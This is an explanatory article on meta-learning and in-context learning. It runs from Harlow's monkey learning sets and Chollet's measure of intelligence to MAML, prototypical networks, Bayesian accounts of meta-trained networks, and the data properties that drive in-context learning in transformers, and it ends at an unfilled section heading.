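# Meta-learning and in-context learning: is the efficiency of learning itself learned?

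## What does it mean to say that learning efficiency is learned?

Meta-learning, or "learning to learn", means training a system on many tasks so that it becomes better at learning new ones. In-context learning is a related ability, best known from large language models, to improve at a task by using examples in the input while the network's parameters stay fixed. Research on both bears on the old question of why some learners need far fewer examples than others to pick up a new skill. Evolution or an engineer might have built this advantage into the learner, or the learner might have acquired it by learning many other things first.

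### Skill and efficiency

Suppose two learners are learning to sort photographs of two unfamiliar kinds of beetle. Both reach 95 percent correct, one after 10 labelled photographs and the other after 1,000. Their skill, meaning their score on a final test, is the same, but the first learned more efficiently. A learning curve shows this difference by plotting each learner's score against the number of examples it has seen. The slope of the curve is a rough measure of efficiency.

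The slope of a learning curve can itself change with experience. Thomas (2019) recounts in *Learning to learn* that the anthropologist Gregory Bateson named this effect in 1942. Bateson called the slope of an ordinary learning curve the rate of "proto-learning". He wrote that when the same subject goes through a series of similar experiments, each curve is somewhat steeper than the last, and he called this steepening "deutero-learning". Psychologists had discussed much the same thing since the 1890s under headings such as "transfer of training". Saying that efficiency is learned means that earlier tasks, not a change in the learner's design, made the later curves steeper.

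A steep curve can mislead, though, because the learner who needed only 10 photographs may have spent years studying other beetles. A fair comparison has to account for what each learner already knew.

### Chollet's definition

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gains on a chosen range of tasks for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience, with more credit for tasks of greater "generalization difficulty". He argued that we learn little about a system from a high score at chess or a video game, because a developer can reach almost any level of skill by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data.

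The scope is the set of tasks used to compare systems, each weighted by how important the evaluator considers it. Someone interested in human-like intelligence would give weight only to tasks that matter to people. Priors are what a learner assumes or knows about a task before it sees any data from it. Chollet counts only relevant knowledge as priors, so knowing facts about opera barely affects the rating of a system that is learning chess.

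Experience is the relevant, new information that the learner receives during training, not the number of examples. Chollet imagines a fast learner that absorbs all it needs in the first ten steps of a fixed hundred-step course, and a slow one that needs all hundred. He counts only ten steps as experience for the fast learner, even if it completes the course, and all hundred for the slow one.

Generalization difficulty measures how far the behavior needed at test time departs from the simplest behavior that would have been good enough in training. Chollet gives the example of labelled points on a line. A learner sees that the point at −0.75 is "false" and the point at 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but this rule fails on a new point at −0.1, which is "true". A learner that had kept both old points and copied the label of the nearer one would have answered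 correctly, though it would have had to store more than the training data required. A task has no generalization difficulty if the shortest rule still works at test time.

Without the technical apparatus, each task contributes the following to the total:

importance of the task × average of [ skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) ]

The average runs over the courses of training the learner might go through. Courses that don't bring it to the required skill add nothing, so a learner that succeeds only some of the time gets a lower rating. Averaging these contributions over every task in the scope gives the measure of intelligence.

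Chollet expresses priors, experience and generalization difficulty as fractions of the information in a task's shortest adequate solution. Suppose both beetle learners face a generalization difficulty of 0.5 and start with priors of 0.2. If the fast learner's experience counts as 0.3, its ratio is 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3), or 1. If the slow learner has to receive the same information ten times, its experience counts as 3, and its ratio is 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 3), or about 0.16. A system that could already sort the beetles would have a ratio near zero, however high its score, because almost nothing in the task would be new to it.

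Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a real system. Chollet measures information by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result. The logician Yuri Gurevich objects to this measure in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) because program lengths depend on the programming language, and changing the language can add a large constant to all of them. In his example, a generalization difficulty of 1/100 becomes nearly 1 when the constant is a million. In addition, no algorithm can compute the shortest length or even approximate it within a fixed margin. Gurevich still finds it hard to deny that efficient skill acquisition is one manifestation of intelligence, and Chollet offers his definition as a useful perspective, not the only correct one. The definition is a good reminder of what to hold equal before comparing two learning curves.

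For simplicity, Chollet also has a system start each task with only its built-in priors. This leaves out any learning that carries over from one task to the next, which is what Harlow's experiments studied, though Chollet notes that one could extend the scheme to lifelong learning.

### Harlow's monkeys

Harry Harlow, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin, published his study of "learning sets" in 1949. According to Thomas (2012), in *Harlow, Harry*, Bateson had drawn only hypothetical curves and thought the effect hard or impossible to demonstrate, but Harlow found a way to measure it. According to *Structure learning in action*, Harlow also complained that most animal experiments treated learning as an isolated episode on a single task, whereas everyday life involves many tasks.

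Harlow showed a monkey two different objects, one of which concealed food, and let it pick one. He used the same pair for a fixed number of trials, commonly six. The food was always under the same object, but the objects changed places at random. He then repeated the procedure with two new objects.

On the first trial of each problem the monkey can only guess. The result shows which object has the food, so from then on the monkey should stay with its first choice if it found food and switch to the other object if it didn't. Psychologists call this strategy "win-stay, lose-shift". An ideal learner is therefore right half the time on trial 1 and every time from trial 2 onward, which is why accuracy on trial 2 became the standard measure.

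Harlow's monkeys worked through 344 such problems. Medin (1972), in *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys*, reports that on the first eight they averaged 52 percent correct on trial 2, barely better than guessing, and improved gradually over the later trials. On the last 112 problems they averaged over 90 percent on trial 2, so almost all the learning now took place between the first trial and the second.

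The design addresses the worry about head starts. The monkeys could not carry over knowledge of which object was right, because the objects were new and the correct ones had no feature in common. They were also not just getting used to the equipment, since animals in these experiments usually practiced moving objects for food beforehand. Instead, the slope of their learning curves changed. In Chollet's terms, the monkeys had acquired a prior about the form of the problems (one object is rewarded, and it continues to be) but not about the answer.

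The monkeys improved partly by dropping bad habits. Medin lists the systematic errors Harlow identified, including returning to a favorite object that never earned a reward and trying the other object after a success. Neither habit is foolish in general, but both waste trials in this task.

Harlow believed that the general ability had replaced specific memories. He wrote that after several hundred problems, the monkeys would probably do little better than chance on the first trial of an old one. Later experiments contradicted him. In one that Medin describes, four monkeys trained at length on 72 pairs of objects still chose correctly about 90 percent of the time after gaps of 30 to 210 days. So monkeys can remember particular answers for months and also learn new ones in a single trial.

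Variety in the problems seems to have mattered, though the studies are not entirely consistent. Riopelle gave monkeys 2,000 trials on six problems, and they then did no better on new problems than monkeys without the training. Riopelle and Moon gave some monkeys a mix of familiar and new problems and others only new ones, and the second group learned new problems better afterward. Yet in another of Riopelle's experiments, five monkeys did ten preliminary problems and then trained on only four objects in every possible combination, and they immediately performed very well with new objects. In that study, an object that was rewarded in one problem was often not rewarded in the next. One possible reading is that the number of objects mattered less than whether the monkeys could succeed by learning fixed answers, but groups of four or five monkeys are too small to do more than suggest this.

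Comparisons between species show how easily priors can be mistaken for learning efficiency. *Learning set formation and conceptualization* (Thomas, 2012) reports that chimpanzees reached 90 to 100 percent correct on trial 2 within about 200 visual object problems, while rats reached only about 55 percent after 1,000. Rats' poor eyesight explains at least part of that gap. When Bailey and Thomas instead used problems in which one odor differed from the others, four rats averaged 76 percent on trial 2 over just 60 problems.

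Harlow's data show that the monkeys' rate of learning rose but not why, and what exactly they learned is still debated. "Win-stay, lose-shift" describes their choices, but Thomas warns that an animal could make those choices without learning any rule, through a habit of quickly associating one object with food. Medin also thought a fairly simple process might explain the data, with expectations of reward carrying over from one problem to another.

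### The outer loop and the inner loop

Machine learning researchers call the fast learning within one task the inner loop, and the slow learning across many tasks that makes it effective the outer loop. In Harlow's experiment, the inner loop is the learning over six trials with one pair of objects, and the outer loop is the learning over the whole run of 344 problems. An animal's outer loop also includes more than its time in the laboratory. *Fast learning without synaptic plasticity in spiking neural networks* likens it to the joint effect of evolution, development and earlier learning.

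Training on many tasks is not enough to make something meta-learning. *Meta-SpikePropamine* distinguishes multi-task learning, where the developer wants a system that performs well on the training tasks, from meta-learning, where the developer wants one that learns new tasks efficiently. A monkey that had memorized the correct object in each of 344 problems would do well at multi-task learning but would still be guessing on trial 2 of problem 345.

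In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), Wang and colleagues rebuilt Harlow's task for an artificial neural network, using photographs instead of objects. At the start of each episode, the program drew new images from a set of 1,000 and picked one to be rewarded throughout. For the test, the researchers set the learning rate to zero, so the network's connections could no longer change, and drew images from a different set of 1,000 not used in training. Any improvement during an episode then had to come from the network's activity, which carried information from one trial to the next. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) includes the progressive speeding-up that Harlow observed among the findings that this kind of model explains.

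The same introduction describes a similar division in the brain. In an experiment where the correct choice kept reversing, improvement from session to session depended on synaptic changes in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, while improvement within a session depended on that region's activity.

An inner loop may also change connection weights. The network in *An active neural mechanism for relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly* learns each new ordered list by quickly changing some of its weights, and a slower process between episodes tunes the network to make those quick changes effective. In-context learning is the case in which the inner loop changes no weights.

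### Weights, context and the transformer

An artificial neural network is a large mathematical function. Its weights are adjustable numbers that determine how strongly one unit affects another. The usual method of setting them is gradient descent, in which a program measures the network's error on some examples, works out which small change to each weight would reduce that error, makes the changes, and repeats this many times.

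Most large language models are transformers, a type of network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), processes it through a stack of layers, and gives a probability for each token that might come next. Attention moves information between positions in the sequence. At each position, the network calculates how relevant each preceding token is and draws in information from those tokens in proportion, so the end of a long text can depend on a detail near its beginning.

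In-weights learning stores information in the model's weights through gradual training, where it stays for every later use. In-context learning relies on information in the input, and its effect disappears with that input. A model needs its weights to complete "The capital of France is" because the answer isn't in the text. If the input pairs invented words with colors and then repeats one of the words, the model can find the right color only in the context. GPT-3, a 2020 language model from OpenAI, made in-context learning famous by picking up tasks from a handful of examples in its input.

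Gradient descent, the outer loop, and in-context learning, the inner loop, correspond to Harlow's two speeds of learning. The match is imperfect because Harlow arranged his problems one after another to study learning to learn, whereas developers train a language model mainly to predict text that nobody has divided into problems. It is not obvious why this training should produce a fast inner loop.

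Two larger questions follow. The first is whether practice on enough varied tasks turns a slow learner into a fast one, and whether the result is a general ability to learn or, as some readers of Chollet would say, one more acquired skill. The second is whether efficiency gained in some domains can suddenly extend to a new one, so that a system that learned slowly there begins to learn fast.

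## How can a system be trained to learn?

A learning algorithm takes in a set of labelled examples and a new input, and returns a prediction for that input. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022), Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues count such a function as a learning algorithm if its predictions improve with more examples. People usually design these functions by hand, and gradient descent is the best-known example. Meta-learning searches for them automatically, an idea Kirsch and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 work.

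The three main families of methods differ in how much of the learning algorithm the designer fixes in advance. A sequence model must learn nearly all of it. A comparison method learns only what counts as similar. MAML keeps ordinary gradient descent and learns a good starting point for it. Training is similar for all three. In each round, called an episode, a program draws a task, gives the system a few examples, and adjusts the weights according to how well the system then does on other examples from the same task.

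### Learning in a network's memory

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a set of numbers, its memory, from each step to the next. In 2001 Sepp Hochreiter, Steven Younger and Peter Conwell proposed using this memory for learning. Their companion paper, *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation* (Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell, 2001), explains that because the memory changes in response to the examples, a recurrent network with random weights already learns, though very inefficiently. Gradient descent on the weights can improve how the memory responds. After training, the fixed weights hold the learning algorithm and the memory holds what the network has learned about the current task.

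In one experiment, the tasks were the sixteen possible functions of two true-or-false inputs, such as AND and OR. A network saw 256 random examples of one function before the task switched to another. At each step it received two inputs and the correct answer to the previous step, so it had to answer before seeing the correct answer but could use all the earlier ones. After training, it needed about ten steps to learn a function. A larger network learned quadratic functions of two variables, which have six coefficients, in about 35 steps.

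Younger and colleagues tried several recurrent designs, and only the long short-term memory network (LSTM) succeeded on every set of functions. An LSTM has gates that control what enters and leaves its memory. They also found that the trained network that handled the sixteen functions had given each function its own four-digit binary code. This is task identification, meaning that the network used the examples only to work out which of the sixteen functions it faced. This was enough because all sixteen had appeared in training.

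Later work made the tasks harder to memorize. In 2016 Adam Santoro and colleagues gave a recurrent network a larger external memory and trained it on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes* (2016) describes this kind of episode, in which a program picks some of the characters, assigns each a random label, and presents drawings one by one, each with the correct label of the drawing before it. The labels change each episode, so the weights can't usefully store which label belongs to which character. Similarly, Harlow's monkeys couldn't rely on remembering which object was correct in earlier problems, because each problem brought two new objects.

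Many newer versions use a transformer, which can look back at all the earlier examples directly. The objective that Kirsch and colleagues use is:

J(θ) = average over tasks of Σⱼ loss( f_θ(first j − 1 examples, xⱼ), yⱼ ), for j = 1 to N

Here θ denotes the network's weights, xⱼ and yⱼ are the j-th input and its label, and f_θ is the network's prediction. The first term measures the network's error with no examples, the second measures its error after one example, and so on, so the loss covers every prefix of the sequence. Each term, averaged over tasks, is one point on a learning curve of error, and J is the area under that curve. Training can reduce J by lowering the final error or by making the error fall sooner, so this loss directly rewards efficient learning.

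The designer chooses the architecture, the loss and the tasks. The system has to learn everything else through training, including how to represent the inputs, how to compare them and how much to rely on a single early example.

### Comparing new inputs with stored examples

The nearest-neighbor method needs no training. It stores the labelled examples and gives a new input the label of the most similar one. It works badly when the measure of similarity is poor. Comparing pixels, for example, can fail because two drawings of the same letter may have few pixels in common. Comparison methods use the same procedure but learn the measure of similarity. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and training adjusts the network until images of the same class have similar embeddings.

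The matching networks of Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, predict a label as follows:

ŷ = Σᵢ a(x̂, xᵢ) yᵢ

The new input is x̂, and the stored examples xᵢ have labels yᵢ. The weights a add up to 1 and are larger for stored examples whose embeddings are closer to the new input's embedding. If two pictures of cats get weights of 0.7 and 0.2 and a picture of a dog gets 0.1, the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9. This weighting is a form of attention, which transformers also use.

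Vinyals and colleagues trained the network under the conditions of the test. Each episode contained a few classes with a few labelled examples of each, and the network had to classify further examples of those classes. They then tested it on Omniglot characters it had never seen. Given one example of each of five characters, it classified new examples correctly 98.1 percent of the time. Comparing raw pixels gave 41.7 percent, and a nearest-neighbor comparison of features from a network trained in the ordinary way to classify the training characters gave 80.0 percent. Much of the improvement over pixels therefore came from ordinary training on other characters, and training in episodes added the rest. Santoro's approach scored 82.8 percent, but in a version without the convolutional layers that help networks with images, so the comparison is uneven.

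Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, made the method simpler still. They average the embeddings of the examples in each class to get a "prototype", and then classify a new input by its distance from each prototype:

cₖ = average of f(xᵢ) over the examples of class k

P(class k | x) = exp(−d(f(x), cₖ)) ÷ Σⱼ exp(−d(f(x), cⱼ))

Here f is the embedding network and d is the squared distance between two embeddings. Learning a new class means computing one average, without changing any weights.

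On *mini*ImageNet, a set of small color photographs, prototypical networks chose among five unfamiliar classes with 49.4 percent accuracy after one example of each and 68.2 percent after five. Basic matching networks reached 43.4 and 51.1 percent, and guessing would give 20. Snell and colleagues argue that a learner with so little data should make very simple assumptions, or it will fit chance features of its few examples. That can't explain the whole difference, because with one example per class the prototype is just that example, and the two methods are equivalent if they use the same distance measure. They found that the choice of distance measure and training on episodes with more classes than the test both mattered a great deal.

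The designer of a prototypical network builds in the assumption that each class forms one cluster around a center. This assumption would fail if the capital and small forms of a letter shared a label, unless the embedding network learned to place the two shapes close together. Comparison methods also suit classification much better than other tasks, such as controlling a robot.

### Learning where gradient descent should start

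Gradient descent already works on an enormous range of problems, but it usually needs many examples. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, kept it as the inner loop and trained only its starting point. Their method, MAML, first takes a copy of the starting weights θ for each task i and improves the copy with a few examples:

inner loop: θᵢ′ = θ − α ∇L_i(θ)

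L_i is the error on task i, the gradient ∇L_i shows how that error changes with each weight, and α sets the size of the step. MAML then measures the error of the adapted weights θᵢ′ on fresh examples from the same task, and changes the original starting point to reduce the total over several tasks:

outer loop: θ ← θ − β ∇_θ Σᵢ L_i(θᵢ′)

The outer gradient is taken with respect to θ, but the errors are computed using θᵢ′. The program must therefore calculate how changing the starting point changes the result of the inner step, which means differentiating through a gradient. This takes extra computation, which an approximation can reduce by leaving that part out.

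MAML minimizes the error after adaptation, whereas ordinary training on all the tasks together would minimize the error before it. Suppose each task is to fit a wave, and the waves are shifted by different amounts. A network trained to fit all of them at once would output something close to a flat line, because the peaks of some waves would cancel the troughs of others. MAML is meant to find starting weights from which a single step is enough to fit any one of the waves, even if the starting weights fit none of them.

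If the designer fixes gradient descent as the inner loop, the system can keep improving as more data arrives, even on unfamiliar tasks. But a learned starting point isn't always a good one. Kirsch and colleagues compared several methods at classifying handwritten digits whose pixels had been randomly mixed, in a different way for each task. After 99 examples, MAML reached 53.7 percent accuracy and plain gradient descent reached 70.3 percent. They suggest that MAML works mainly by reusing features, which helps less when tasks vary so widely. A transformer that learned in context reached 73.7 percent, but an LSTM with the same training reached only 25.4 percent. Leaving more to training can therefore improve results, but they depend heavily on the architecture.

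Large language models have since made sequence models by far the most widely used family. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) describes frontier models as implicitly meta-trained, because their training data comes from a rich mixture of unknown sources. Researchers still study the other families. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reviews fast adaptation by meta-learning alongside in-context learning, as two ways of fitting a predictor to its circumstances. *Episodic fine-tuning prototypical networks for optimization-based few-shot learning* (2024) develops prototypical networks further for classifying sounds. It is less clear how much prototypical networks and MAML are used in practice today.

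### Why the trained network resembles a Bayesian predictor

A Bayesian predictor begins with a set of possible explanations and a prior probability for each. Every observation shifts probability toward the explanations that predicted it well. The predictor forecasts the next observation by averaging the forecasts of all the explanations, weighted by their current probabilities. Writing such a predictor by hand is often impractical, because someone has to specify every explanation and the averaging may take too much computation.

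*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang et al., 2019) shows why a sequence model can arrive at the same forecasts without being programmed to make them. In each episode, a program draws a task according to its frequency in training and generates a sequence from it. The network receives the sequence but not the identity of the task. At each step it assigns probabilities to the possible next items, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next item. Over a sequence, these losses add up to minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the whole sequence.

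Since the task is hidden, the network can do no better on average than to match the overall frequency of each sequence:

P(sequence) = Σ over tasks of P(task) × P(sequence | task)

Any other assignment of probabilities has a higher average loss. A predictor that matches these frequencies must also forecast the next item correctly from the items so far, and the laws of probability fix what that forecast is:

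P(next | so far) = Σ over tasks of P(task | so far) × P(next | task, so far)

Training pushes the network toward the Bayes-optimal forecast, the one with the lowest expected error over the task distribution. That distribution, meaning the range of training tasks and how often each occurs, acts as the prior. The most computationally demanding part of the inference happens once, in the outer loop, and afterward a forecast only requires running the network. Prior-fitted networks are designed to use this, and their developers choose the prior by writing the program that generates the training tasks.

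The argument holds only if the network can represent the ideal predictor, training finds it, and there is enough training data. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested how close real networks come to this ideal. They chose 14 kinds of task for which they could calculate the ideal solution. Ten were prediction problems, and four were bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two options with uncertain rewards. They trained ten LSTMs on each kind, with 20 steps per episode. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the ideal predictors and agents, and separate training runs converged on the same behavior.

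Mikulik and colleagues also compared the networks' internal states with those of the ideal solution. They could translate a network's states into the ideal solution's and get nearly the same outputs, but translation in the other direction was less accurate, probably because the networks keep unnecessary detail. An ideal coin predictor tracks only the number of heads and tails, so heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads leave it in the same state, whereas a network's state may also depend on their order. The match in behavior is stronger evidence than the internal comparison, because even untrained networks did well on part of that comparison on the bandit problems. These checks were possible because all 14 kinds of task were simple enough to solve exactly, which most realistic tasks are not.

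### A worked example with coins

Suppose every coin in training lands heads with probability 0.9 or 0.1, and the two kinds are equally common. Before the first toss, the ideal trained learner gives heads a probability of 0.5. If the first toss is a head, the probability that this is a 0.9 coin rises from 0.5 to 0.9, because 0.9 coins land heads nine times as often as 0.1 coins. The learner then gives heads a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, on the next toss.

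Laplace's rule estimates the probability of heads as (heads + 1) ÷ (tosses + 2). After one head it gives 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67. This rule is also Bayes-optimal, but when every probability of heads between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A network can learn it too. Ortega and colleagues trained a small LSTM to predict coins of unknown bias, and its memory states formed almost the same grid as the counts of heads and tails that the rule uses. The same training procedure can therefore produce both learners, which differ only in the coins they practiced on.

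The table compares them. Extra loss means loss beyond that of a forecaster who knows the coin's true probability. One bit is the loss from giving a probability of one half to an outcome that then happens.

| | Trained on 0.9 and 0.1 coins | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of heads after one head | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Forecast of heads after two heads | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Extra loss on a 0.9 coin (90 heads, 10 tails) | 1.0 bit | 3.7 bits |
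| Forecast of heads after 60 heads and 40 tails | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Extra loss on a 0.6 coin (60 heads, 40 tails) | 45.9 bits | 3.0 bits |

The specialized learner is more efficient on the coins it trained for. Ortega and colleagues give a general bound that explains its low loss. Over a sequence of any length, a Bayesian predictor's extra loss is at most the logarithm of 1 ÷ (prior probability of the true task). With two equally likely coins, this is at most one bit.

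A coin that lands heads with probability 0.6 has a prior probability of zero, so the bound gives no guarantee. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of the 0.9 coin by nine, and each tail divides them by nine. A hundred tosses of the 0.6 coin produce about 20 more heads than tails, which makes the odds more than a billion billion to one in favor of the 0.9 coin. The learner's estimate settles near 0.9, and more data only moves it closer. The 0.9 coin explains 40 tails poorly, but the only alternative in the prior is the 0.1 coin, which fits the tosses far worse. Someone who predicted "50 percent" every time would lose only 2.9 bits over the hundred tosses. The specialized learner is faster than Laplace's rule because its prior is narrower, but Laplace's rule converges to 0.6 because it excludes no coin in advance.

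These figures describe the ideal predictor. A run of 60 heads and 40 tails would almost never appear in a real network's training data for such coins, so its predictions would depend on how it happens to generalize to unfamiliar sequences, and they might be better or worse than the ideal predictor's.

Genewein and colleagues tried to narrow the broad prior. They trained networks on coins of every bias, then searched for a short prefix that would prepare the networks for a smaller set of coins. For a single coin with a probability of 0.2, they found a prefix that made the forecasts optimal, although it was made of specially tuned numbers rather than actual tosses. For an equal mixture of 0.2 and 0.8 coins, no prefix they tried worked well enough, but retraining the weights did. The failure fits a Bayesian account, in which evidence about a coin draws the learner toward one bias and can't leave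 it expecting either of two very different ones. Context can select a task within the prior, but some changes to the prior itself require the outer loop.

### Baxter's theory

The Bayesian argument gives little indication of how many training tasks are enough. A system trained on too few may learn regularities that hold only for those tasks. Jonathan Baxter analyzed this problem in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000).

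Baxter represents a learner's prior as a hypothesis space, the set of rules it is willing to consider. The space has to be large enough to contain a good rule for every task but small enough for a few examples to single that rule out. The learner receives n tasks from an "environment", which is a task distribution, with m examples of each. From a family of possible spaces it picks one whose best rules fit all the training tasks well. Baxter proves that if m is large enough and

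n ≥ (256 ÷ ε²) × log(8C ÷ δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new tasks ≤ error on training tasks + ε.

Both errors are averages over tasks and assume the best rule in the chosen space. C measures how varied the family of spaces is. Halving the permitted gap ε requires at least four times as many tasks, but the number of tasks required grows only with the logarithm of C.

Taken literally, the theorem gives a figure of more than 100,000 tasks for a gap of 0.1 with 95 percent confidence, even when C has its smallest possible value. Snell and colleagues got excellent results on Omniglot with 4,800 training classes, counting rotated characters as separate classes, though a program can combine these into a vast number of episodes. The theorem's figure is always sufficient, but far fewer tasks are often enough.

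A second result applies to networks that use the same learned features for every task. With n training tasks, each task needs about a + b ÷ n examples, leaving out constant factors. Here a is the number of examples a task would need if the right features were already known, and b reflects how complicated the possible features are. If a is 10 and b is 1,000, a single task needs 1,010 examples, while 10 tasks need 110 each and 100 tasks need 20 each. The examples needed to find the features are spread across the tasks, but each task still needs at least 10, however many tasks there are.

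The benefit carries over to new tasks because the learner now has to choose only among the rules in one space, not those in the whole family. Baxter describes an experiment of this kind from 1998, in which he and Peter Bartlett trained a measure of distance on 400 Japanese characters and then used it unchanged to learn 2,600 others.

The guarantee applies to the average, so individual tasks can still go badly. If the average error on new tasks is 5 percent, up to a tenth of them could have errors of 50 percent or more. The guarantee also requires new tasks to come from the same environment as the training tasks. The 0.6 coin comes from outside that environment, so the learner would be just as unprepared for it no matter how many more 0.9 and 0.1 coins it practiced with.

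## What in the training data makes a transformer learn from its context?

In Santoro's method, a program gives every character a new label in each episode, so a network can't rely on stored labels and has to use the context. A language model's training text isn't arranged this way. Most words keep roughly the same meaning from one document to the next, so a model could store a great deal in its weights. Yet language models also learn in context. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues tested whether statistical features that text shares with other natural data cause this learning.

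One of these features is burstiness, the tendency of an item to appear several times close together and then not for a long while. The name of a small town may appear many times in one article and not at all in the next thousand. Text also contains many rare words, and a word can have several meanings, though it usually keeps the same one within a document. Chan and colleagues added such features to artificial data one at a time and measured each one's effect.

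### Two ways to reach the right answer

The data came from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. Each training sequence contained eight drawings, each followed by its label, and then a ninth drawing, the query. A 12-layer transformer had to predict the query's label. Every character kept the same label throughout training.

In a "bursty" sequence, the query's character appeared three times among the eight drawings. A second character also appeared three times, so the network couldn't succeed by giving the most common label. In other sequences, the program picked characters at random from the 1,600 used in training, so the query's character appeared among the eight drawings in only about one sequence in 200.

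A network can solve a bursty sequence by remembering the character's label from earlier training, which is in-weights learning, or by finding a matching drawing in the sequence and copying its label, which is in-context learning. Both give the same answer, so performance in training can't reveal which one the network uses. Chan and colleagues therefore added two tests:

- For in-context learning, the sequence showed four drawings each of two characters that the network had never seen, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random. The researchers compared only the network's scores for those two labels, so guessing would be right half the time.
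- For in-weights learning, the characters and labels were those of training, but the query's character did not appear among the eight. Guessing would be right about once in 1,600 times.

The labels 0 and 1 had stood for other characters in training. If anything, this made the in-context test harder, because the network had to ignore those pairings.

### What makes memorizing less useful

The transformer did better on the in-context test and worse on the in-weights test as the share of bursty training sequences increased. Without bursty sequences, the context almost never contains the answer, so a network can reduce its error only by memorizing. When most sequences are bursty, a single procedure for matching and copying works for every character, which leaves less error for memorizing to remove. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) reports a similar effect in a different artificial task, where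 networks trained on burstier data tended to skip an early phase of memorizing. In Chan's experiment, the in-context ability often faded with longer training (discussed in a later section).

The number of character classes also mattered. Chan and colleagues kept 90 percent of sequences bursty and raised the number of classes from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the drawings. In-context learning improved at each step, and in-weights learning declined. With 12,800 equally common classes, a network has 128 times as many labels to store as with 100 and sees each class 1/128 as often, but the matching procedure doesn't get any longer. Fewer encounters can't be the whole explanation, because the network with 1,600 classes memorized more slowly even after the same number of encounters per class. The step to 12,800 is also harder to interpret than the step to 1,600, because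 some characters look the same when rotated or flipped, so identical drawings could carry different labels.

Chan and colleagues tested that second effect separately by giving each character several possible labels. For each sequence, the program picked one of them at random and used it throughout. More labels per character led to more in-context learning. If a character has ten equally likely labels, memorizing the training data perfectly gives the right one only a tenth of the time, whereas an earlier example in the sequence shows which label is right.

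In-context learning tended to increase when the images within a class varied more, which surprised the researchers. In the easiest condition, every class consisted of a single image. Other conditions added random noise to the image, and the hardest used all 20 drawings of each character, by 20 different people. Greater variation makes both in-context learning and memorizing harder, since the network can no longer look for an identical image. It apparently harmed memorizing more, because a network that relies on its weights has to recognize the character among 1,600, while one that uses the context only has to judge which of a few drawings resembles the query. The benefit had a limit, because the full set of drawings was difficult for both strategies.

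Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling*, found that these conditions are not enough for more complicated images. A transformer they trained on bursty sequences of photographs and textures from three standard collections did not learn in context. It did when they put exact copies of the query image into the context. On Omniglot, a single exact copy was enough.

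In their explanation, the network has to learn two steps to read the context. It must connect each label with the image before it, and it must find the image that matches the query. Neither step reduces the error until the other works, so gradient descent gets little signal for learning either one. When the context contains an exact copy of the query image, matching is trivial, and the network can first learn to connect labels with images. Text contains many exact copies because words repeat letter for letter, but two photographs of a dog differ.

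Both this result and Chan's result that variation helps fit the idea that the outcome depends on how hard matching is to learn compared with memorizing. They seem to conflict because the two experiments changed different things. In Chan's easiest condition, each class was a single image, so it was easy to match but also very easy to memorize. Bratulić and colleagues made matching easy while keeping the classes as varied as before, and they also found that a harder memorizing task makes in-context learning more likely.

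Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) gave this idea some theoretical support in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*. They proved that, for a family of simplified transformers, the statistics of the data govern the competition between the two kinds of learning. They describe tasks in which the answer depends on how tokens are related, not on which tokens they are. If "A B ... A" should be followed by "B", then "U V ... U" should be followed by "V", and the same mechanism solves both. A network that has learned the relation can apply it to tokens it has never seen. They also found that when several in-context mechanisms could solve a task, the random starting weights determined which one the network learned.

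### How common and rare items allow both

In Chan and colleagues' experiments up to this point, better in-context learning came with worse in-weights learning, and no network could maintain both, although large language models do. The researchers suspected that the difference arose because they had sampled every character equally often.

Words are not equally common. Their frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law:

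P(item of rank r) ∝ 1 ÷ r^α

Items are ranked from most to least common, and the exponent α sets how unequal their frequencies are. At α = 0, all items are equally common. At α = 1, the second item is half as common as the first, and the tenth is a tenth as common. With 12,800 classes, the ten most common then account for about 29 percent of all draws. At α = 3, the three most common account for 97 percent.

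Chan and colleagues trained transformers on 12,800 character classes, varying the Zipf exponent α of the class frequencies. At α = 0, the networks learned in context but stored almost nothing about individual characters. At large exponents, they memorized the common characters but did not learn in context. Networks did well on both tests only at α = 1, where the common characters appeared often enough to be memorized, while the rare ones still made up most of the data, so using the context improved predictions during training. No network memorized the rare characters at any exponent.

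English and many other languages have an exponent close to 1, which is suggestive, but Chan and colleagues warn that the best value may depend on the details of training. The α = 1 networks also looked less capable under a stricter test. When the researchers allowed any label from training as an answer, not only the two in the sequence, the networks often gave a label that was not in the sequence. They still did better than chance, so they had the ability to learn from context but a weaker tendency to use it.

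### Is the same true of real text?

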